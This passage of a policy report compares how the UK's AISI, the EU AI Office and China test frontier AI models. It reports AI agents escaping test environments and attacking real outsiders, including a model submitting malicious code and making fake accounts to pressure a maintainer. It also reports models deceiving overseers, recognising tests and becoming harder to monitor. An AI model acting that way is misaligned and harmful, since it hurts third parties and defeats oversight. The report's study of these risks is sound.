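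Ministers quickly used these results in an open letter to businesses in April 2026. They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, as the law firm Wiggin reports in *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, they also cited AISI's estimate that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, an eightfold increase in a year if that rate held. AISI bases this estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. It describes its set of tasks as narrow, so the estimate is weaker evidence about attacks on real, defended networks.

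AISI has followed Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere. It found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a Claude model released four months earlier, a gap at the lower end of AISI's range. Because the two government bodies used different tests and roughly agree, the estimate is more credible than either result would be alone.

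### Chemistry and biology

AISI publishes far less about the weapons at the top of Kyle's list. In its research agenda, AISI names dual-use science as a priority but states in a footnote that it won't describe the work there. AISI does run such tests, with help from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists assistance with biology and chemistry among the subjects the government tested over two years.

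On 26 October 2026, AISI published two studies of specialised biological AI, such as tools for designing proteins. In one, researchers examined whether coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to a dangerous tool gives less protection than it seems, because an outsider could have an agent rebuild it from the scientific paper. In the other, researchers removed hazardous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The method worked and was selective, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new data.

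Neither study measures how much a general-purpose chatbot would help a novice make a weapon. Officials still worry about this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, refers to a speech in October in which the head of MI5, the domestic security service, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. This worry is a reason both to test for the danger and to keep the results secret. An outsider can give AISI the marks for naming, funding and testing in this area, but can't judge how good the tests are.

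### Replication and escape

AISI's researchers test for loss of control by breaking it down into the skills a model would need. They diagram which skills depend on which others and build a task for each one, often with simulated websites and networks. By May 2025 they had a benchmark of 50 tasks for autonomous replication. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another AI model acting as a judge. AISI released its replication benchmark, RepliBench, at about the same time.

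This approach shows which skills are improving and which are still missing. It can also make a model look closer to replicating than it is. Suppose replication takes ten independent steps and a model completes each 90% of the time. It would complete all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it could notice its mistakes and try again.

In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed environment where evaluators and companies run them. A month later AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that knows it is running at AISI can easily guess that it is being tested, which weakens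 any propensity evaluation.

AISI also tests the safeguards that developers put around their models and the monitors that they use to oversee AI agents.

### Persuasion and crime

AISI needs human participants to test persuasion, and its study with more than 76,000 of them appeared in *Science* in December 2025. A smaller experiment uses a game in which one player acts as a detective and chats with another to work out that player's gender. The other player has instructions either to tell the truth or to deceive. AISI's chatbot can play either role, so researchers can measure how well it lies and detects lies without exposing anyone to harm. They consider these skills relevant to loss of control as well as to fraud, because a model that acted to avoid correction might have to deceive the people overseeing it.

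Two publications in 2026 continued this line of work. One showed that the phrasing of a question affects how much models flatter the user. The other introduced RealityTest, a benchmark for whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. It covers both speech and text, and includes five languages. Few other AISI publications deal with performance outside English.

AISI first tested whether models would comply with requests for help with crime. It worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with offences such as embezzlement. Some requests were openly criminal, while others could have had an innocent purpose. Researchers reworded the requests to create a larger set, ran them on several models, and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledges that these tests covered only text and single exchanges, and measured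 only whether the model complied. A detailed but useless answer can count as substantial, which is also a weakness of CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2.

In early 2026 AISI published a framework for measuring how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This is closer to measuring uplift, which matters more to the police than compliance does. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), the programme covered risk modelling, technical research and interventions, but in mid-2025 AISI had not yet decided what the interventions would be.

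### What AISI published in 2026

AISI's blog allows a rough comparison of its output with its mandate. The count below covers the 41 posts from 2 February to 26 October 2026 and AISI's letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November. It excludes any other posts from November, and there were none in January. Each post is counted once, under the main subject of its title and summary. Fifteen posts are undated, but all appear between dated ones.

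| Main subject | Example in the February 2025 announcement? | Place in the May 2025 agenda | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence and defence | Yes | Cyber misuse | 9 |
| Unsanctioned action and deception | No | Autonomous systems | 6 |
| Escape and evasion of oversight | No | Autonomous systems | 4 |
| Chemical and biological | Yes | Dual-use science | 2 |
| Manipulation and human influence | No | Human influence | 2 |
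| AI at work and in wider use | No | Societal resilience | 2 |
| Fraud and other crime | Yes | Criminal misuse | 1 |
| Safeguards in general | No | Safeguard analysis | 1 |
| Evaluation methods and tools | No | Science of evaluations | 6 |
| Partnerships, funding and policy | No | None | 9 |

Of the 27 posts about a particular risk or safeguard, 12 deal with the examples in Kyle's announcement, and nine of those are about hacking. Only one post is about crime, the main addition of February 2025, although AISI also announced a partnership on voice security with the company ElevenLabs. Ten posts are about unsanctioned action, escape or oversight, which the announcement doesn't mention. That is more than hacking, but the lead depends on two posts, about cheating and the July testing incident, that both came out of cyber tests. Counting them under hacking would put hacking ahead by 11 to 8.

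AISI has kept to the exclusions more closely than to the additions. None of the posts is about bias or freedom of speech. Otherwise, the published work matches the research agenda much better than it matches the ministerial announcement, as expected, since AISI's own researchers wrote the agenda and had to be able to carry it out.

A count of posts doesn't measure how much money or effort went into each subject, because a notice about a new partnership counts as much as a year-long study. It also leaves out what AISI tells ministers and companies in private. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and most of these vulnerabilities have no post of their own. The bias is probably largest for chemistry and biology, where two posts in ten months may represent one of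 AISI's biggest programmes or one of its smallest.

### The Mythos 5 incident

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) most important finding of 2026 about model behaviour came from a capability test. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, making 122 attempts in total. To see the models' full ability, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In some attempts, agents went outside the exercise and targeted real people and organisations.

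AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical paper as stating that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real harm.

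These figures don't give a rate for each model, because a model with more runs had more chances to misbehave. The conditions were also unusual, since AISI had asked the agents to attack something and had removed protections that ordinary users would face. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* makes this point and argues that models in such tests don't necessarily go rogue on their own. But AISI didn't ask any agent to attack an outsider, and it hadn't expected behaviour this severe. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw signs of possible deception.

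The main uncertainty is whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. If it believed the exercise was fictional, it made a factual mistake that better labelling might prevent. Attacking targets it knew were real would be a more serious fault. AISI at first found the evidence mixed. In October, it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that researchers had replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The result is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it thought the target was fictional. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be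 due to their recognising the test.

GPT-6 Astra's more frequent supply-chain attacks, which AISI reported on 28 September, took place entirely in simulation. These attacks target software that other programs depend on. Within two months of the July incident, the institute had a repeatable test for the kind of behaviour it had come across by accident. A simulation can't harm outsiders, and researchers can run it many times on each model, but they can be less sure whether the model treats the situation as real.

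AISI had planned such work well before the incident. Its 2025 agenda included propensity evaluations for self-preservation, subverting controls and direct attempts to cause catastrophe. AISI also pointed out that rare behaviour is hard to detect. If a model takes a harmful action once in every 1,000 runs, a test of 122 runs has only about an 11% chance of catching it, but a company that runs the same model millions of times will see the behaviour regularly.

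### Risks during development

A test shortly before release protects the public from a finished product, but agents that act outside their instructions can do damage earlier, as soon as someone gives them tools and a network connection. The first people to do so are usually the developers and their testers. On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a statement on the problems facing organisations that build advanced AI and the technical practices they most urgently need. The institute had already changed the security of its own evaluations after July, and described those changes on 1 October.

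In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the same concern. They identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including weak controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release. Then, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human input. He based this warning on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI's directors published their own briefing the same day, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s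 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

In this case the testers helped set the national priority, instead of working from a list ministers gave them. The April letter to businesses followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. This weakens any attempt to explain Britain's tests by its official lists, because AISI's findings and advice feed into those lists.

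There are few published tests for the prime minister's main worry. The 2023 mandate suggested tracking whether models could help to create more powerful systems, but none of the six risk areas in the 2025 agenda is named after this, and none of the 42 posts is mainly about it. The closest is the study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools. More funding may change this. The latest Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though that total doesn't show how much will go to testing. Burnham also wants AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

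### Access to American models

AISI relies on voluntary access, which mattered little while developers were willing to cooperate, but in September 2026 the arrangement came under strain twice. First, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the report with Burnham in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

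On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official, who explained to Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, says more specifically that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

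There is a reasonable case for testing at home first, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is sensitive and could leak from each additional tester. But the second tester can get a model too late for its tests to be useful. These models were already on sale when the news broke. AISI could still test the public versions, with their safeguards on, but its findings could no longer lead to repairs before release. Its report on GPT-6 Astra, published four days after Politico's story, shows that AISI could still study American models, but not that it had received this one early.

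On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access to their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its access before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't require them to. It is unclear whether AISI tested the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November before they came out.

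AISI still has no statutory powers over model access. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri described it as still relying on the goodwill of the leading companies, and argued that it should prove its value beyond those relationships. Testing open-weight models is already one way to do so. The Commons committee wants to go further and close the legal gap. It warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access nor the disclosure of incidents, and leaves no way to force action when AISI and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

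A statute would give AISI a stronger position with a company that simply preferred not to cooperate, but it would help less in a dispute like September's. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company might then have to choose between obeying British law and following a request from the White House.

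## What does the European Union test and require?

The European Union goes further than Britain or the United States in obliging companies to test their models, but it is unclear whether its regulator has tested any. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI have to ask a developer for access to a closed model, whereas the Commission can demand it and fine a developer that refuses. Europe's risk list is also tied more closely to its testing plans, because the AI Office hired contractors for almost the same risk categories that developers use to assess their models.

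### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build products on the model.

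The definition of systemic risk doesn't mention any particular danger, so it covers an engineered pandemic but could equally cover mass discrimination if that were possible only with the most advanced models. A danger that older and cheaper models already pose is hard to call systemic, however serious it is.

The simplest way for a model to qualify is by the amount of computation used to train it. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter for each token of training data. By that rule, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it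 has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Unlike the American threshold for a covered frontier model, the European threshold doesn't depend on hacking ability, so it can also cover models that are dangerous in other ways. It still leaves out specialised biological tools like those AISI studied in October, because they aren't general-purpose models.

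Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article doesn't list any dangerous capabilities, so a developer couldn't tell from it alone what to test for.

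### The Commission's powers

*Article 92* in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law, if the documents the Office has requested are not enough to tell. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

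The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, allows the Commission to request access to items including a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation, because a company could otherwise record the test questions and train its next model on them.

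The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not require this for a recall, which must only be necessary and appropriate, like any other measure. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the law.

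A recall works much better against a closed model than an open one. If a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can order it to stop distributing them but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The list of dangers that Article 55 lacks is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter, from July 2025, specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

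- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear**: enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control**: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**: strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

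The CBRN and cyber definitions largely concern uplift, meaning whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do. A model that only repeats textbook chemistry therefore shouldn't count for much. Loss of control is the broadest of the four risks. The Code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to changes to its goals, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of better AI systems among the possible causes.

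Unlike the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Code covers nuclear and radiological weapons and automated AI research. The two lists otherwise overlap heavily, but they aren't independent, because Yoshua Bengio led the international report and also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code.

Signing the Code is voluntary, which complicates the coverage mark for required tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign, because regulators would then assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But Article 55 of the Act reserves that presumption for developers that meet a harmonised European standard. It lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, though the Code's own objectives state that adherence isn't conclusive evidence. A developer that doesn't sign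 must still evaluate its models and convince the Commission that its alternative approach is adequate. Testing for the four risks is therefore binding in substance for signatories, and it remains a strong default for other developers.

### Identifying further risks

Besides the four specified risks, a signatory must list other risks that might be systemic, starting from the five areas of harm in the Act's definition. The Code's examples include major accidents, privacy, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. In doing so, the signatory must consider past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It must also consider information from other bodies that the AI Office endorses for the purpose, and the Code gives the international network of testing institutes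 as an example. British or Japanese findings could therefore become part of a signatory's European compliance file.

The developer then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code also lists characteristics that strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that happens quickly or can't be reversed.

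Suppose a company is considering whether its new model might discriminate against job applicants. Non-discrimination is one of the Code's examples, and thousands of employers might use the model, so the harm could spread widely. But much weaker models can discriminate too, so the company could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off the final list. It would have to explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which could disagree. Under the wider list, companies must therefore consider bias, which AISI dropped in 2025, but there is no guarantee that anyone will test for it.

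The Code also requires less measurement of these further risks. For each of the four specified risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Developers will therefore probably put most of their testing effort into the four specified risks.

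### What counts as an adequate evaluation

The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, which it defines as going beyond best practice. The results must be accurate within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by other researchers. Acceptable methods include question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming (attacking the model to find weaknesses) and uplift studies. For nuclear weapons and other secret subjects, developers may use proxy tests in place of classified material. They must also do some open-ended testing, since fixed questions rarely reveal unexpected behaviour.

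The EU's requirements for elicitation are unusually detailed. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. For example, a developer testing for attacks by a well-funded criminal group can't give the model one attempt and a tiny compute budget and then report that it failed. AISI's results show how much difference a larger compute budget can make.

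The Code also specifies who should do the testing and what they need:

| Requirement | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | A relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal workings, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
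| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Evidence for the AI Office | All relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation |

Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the developer must give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally can't block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

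These requirements are far more specific than those in California's SB 53, but like SB 53, the Code doesn't specify benchmarks or passing scores. Each company therefore defines its own risk tiers and decides when the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can compare these limits because it receives each developer's unredacted safety framework, but it needs its own tests to judge whether the limits are reasonable.

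### From the risk list to contracts

To obtain such tests, the European Commission put out a €9,080,000 tender for technical help with AI safety. The notice for the *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender divides the work into six lots. Lots 1 to 4 cover CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four risks as the Code. Lot 5 covers "sociotechnical risks", which have no counterpart among those four. Lot 6 pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which the other lots can use.

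The contractors on the first five lots have similar tasks, though the scope varies. They hold workshops with the AI Office to develop scenarios in which a model could cause harm, then turn those scenarios into thresholds. They adapt existing public evaluations and build new ones that stay private to the Commission, so that developers can't train on them. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks, brief the AI Office on new models and incidents, and, on request, carry out complex work such as red-teaming and uplift studies.

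In February 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced that it would lead the consortium for the CBRN lot for the next three years. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add expertise in threat modelling, weapons and evaluation engineering. FAR.AI also does red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

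SecureBio, which already had a contract with the American testing centre, is responsible for the biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). It will supply existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for scenarios that current tests miss. It will also measure how experts perform so that the AI Office can compare models' scores with theirs. For biology, at least, the Commission can start with existing tests, although a question set like the Virology Capabilities Test can't replace an uplift study.

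The budget is small for so many tasks. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or about €500,000 a year over three years. That could pay for a few specialists and a good set of automated tests, but large uplift trials for every risk would quickly use it up. CAISSI's $10 million a year looks generous by comparison, but it has to cover the centre's whole operation.

Comparing the Code and the tender with the eleven categories used for other governments shows how closely they match.

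| Capability | Place in the Code | Closest tender lot |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Specified risk | Lot 2 |
| Biological | Specified, within CBRN | Lot 1 |
| Chemical | Specified, within CBRN | Lot 1 |
| Radiological and nuclear | Specified, within CBRN | Lot 1 |
| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | Within loss of control | Lot 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Within loss of control | Lot 3 |
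| Unsanctioned action and deception | Within loss of control | Lot 3 |
| Manipulation | Specified risk | Lot 4 |
| Fraud and other crime | Illegal content is an example of a further risk | None of its own |
| Foreign influence and hidden backdoors | Not a listed risk, but developers must check training data for tampering | None of its own |
| Failures in languages other than English | Not listed | None of its own |

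Eight of the eleven categories fall within a specified risk and have a matching lot. Neither CAISSI's mandate nor AISI's research agenda lists as many. Language failures are absent, which is strange because the union has 24 official languages and a safeguard that works only in English would leave most people unprotected in their first language. Lot 5 could cover language failures and some kinds of crime, but the notice doesn't define "sociotechnical".

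The timing suggests that the Code did not directly determine the contracts. The notice refers to August 2025 as still to come, so the Commission was preparing the tender at about the same time as experts were finishing the Code, and both probably drew on the same earlier drafts. Even so, the EU is the clearest case so far of a risk list and a testing budget with the same structure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

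The AI Office began by asking for documents. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

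On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent the requests to more than 30 providers, the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. The legal basis is the European Commission's *Article 91*, which covers requests for documents and information. Refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine, and fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

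By then, the AI Office had specific incidents from the summer to ask about. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, connects the requests to two incidents. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies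 volunteered were insufficient.

In November, after the next round of answers, the Commission again asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a company could argue that an internal test falls under this exception. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. The Code is consistent with this broader reading, since signatories are expected to manage risks throughout development.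 Under the narrower reading, the Act would do little to regulate models before they go on the market, the stage at which some of this year's most alarming behaviour appeared.

### Has the AI Office tested a model itself?

The available evidence suggests that the AI Office hasn't evaluated any models, at least under Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, and if necessary with fines and removal from the market. They would have had less reason to ask for evaluations if these were already under way. In addition, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only when the information it has gathered is insufficient, and in November it was still gathering information.

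This doesn't rule out less formal testing. Anyone can evaluate a model that is on sale to the public, and FAR.AI's contract includes assessments of frontier models. The AI Office may have results that it hasn't published, perhaps for the same security reasons that keep British weapons tests private. For now, the EU clearly earns the marks for naming the four specified risks and funding tests of them. It also earns the mark for required tests, though the Code is voluntary. The evidence is not yet strong enough to give it the marks for testing and public reporting.

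A shortage of staff may be part of the explanation. The evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each provider that received a request in August. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises around 40 further contract posts during 2027, if the budget allows. Some recruits would build benchmarks and run evaluations, but others would be lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of testers won't double.

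### External and embedded evaluators

The AI Office has so few testers of its own that it will depend heavily on the outside evaluators developers hire. A developer could choose a friendly or inexperienced evaluator, so the AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The experts responded positively overall but had questions about how to judge financial and managerial independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

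Independent evaluators are hard to find because the field is small, and developers will want to hire any organisation good enough to test models for the Commission. Before the Commission appoints an expert for its own evaluations, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to refuse everyone with such a contract, which would exclude many of the people who know the models best.

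An independent evaluator who has only a few weeks with a finished model learns little about the company's internal work. On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals for an online workshop on "embedded evaluation", to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes evaluators who are independent of the company but have employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could examine the company's incident records and the models it uses only internally, and this access would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack.

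The AI Office hasn't decided how this would work. It is asking who would grade the evaluators, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their reports. An evaluator who spends months inside a company may come to share its outlook, so the call raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and requiring a gap before they take other jobs.

### Objections to the European approach

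Developers have complained about the cost of evaluations and the risk to their intellectual property, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026). The cost is probably modest for the companies concerned. If a developer assigned five people to each of the four specified risks for the recommended 20 business days, the work would take 400 working days, or a little under two years of one person's time. Compute, outside evaluators and uplift trials could raise the cost several times over, but a company that can train a model above the threshold can afford it. The Code also adjusts the effort to the risk, encourages companies to share methods, and lets them avoid repeating assessments that are still valid. These concessions matter most to smaller developers, which can also ask the AI Office for support.

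The intellectual property objection is more serious, because a model's weights are valuable and a thief could use the model without its safeguards. Article 55 protects trade secrets, and the implementing regulation requires the Commission's experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. A developer can also object to an expert who isn't independent. But if the Commission tells a company to disable its logs, the company can no longer check what the evaluators did. The Commission could reduce the risk by testing on the developer's premises and asking for the weights only when an evaluation needs them.

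The shortage of staff is harder to fix. Contractors can supply specialists whom the AI Office couldn't recruit, and the extra posts will help if the money arrives. But the Office's own staff still have to read the developers' reports, decide which claims to doubt and defend those decisions against companies' lawyers. The open letter argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and called for the capacity to verify them, including claims about compute use and evaluation results. The AI Office has broad powers but few testers, so it will have to choose its cases carefully, and a company may reasonably guess that its model won't be examined.

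Some of the categories, such as "loss of control" and "risks to society as a whole", may also be too broad to test. The tender addresses this reasonably well for the specified risks by paying contractors to break each one down into scenarios, thresholds and evaluations. AISI has already broken autonomous replication down into separate skills in a similar way. This approach works less well for sociotechnical risks. A tester can check whether a model flatters a distressed user, but the effect on public mental health depends on how millions of people use it over months or years. Besides tests, contractors on Lot 5 will need surveys and studies of models in use, whose results will usually arrive after the model is on the market.

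## What does China test and require?

China sets passing scores for AI models, unlike the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. But the scores apply almost entirely to what a chatbot says rather than what it could help someone do. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public should have at least 3,000 test questions on subjects such as subversion, discrimination and privacy. It doesn't have to test whether the model can hack a network, help make a pathogen or escape human control. Chinese researchers do run such tests, notably at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, but there is no sign of a rule requiring developers to run them.

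### The 31 content risks

Seven government agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued binding measures on generative AI services in July 2023. The technical detail comes from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets out what providers should assess before they file a service with the regulator. Providers should submit the assessment report with the filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with the same list of risks and main passing scores. It took effect on 1 November 2025 (SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025)).

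Both documents list 31 risks in five groups and set a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 100 |
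| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health | 140 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers, for example in medicine | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and three-quarters of them concern core values or discrimination. The whole bank needs at least 2,000 questions, so a provider can decide how to use the other 870. Some could cover weapons, but neither document requires this.

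### From training data to passing scores

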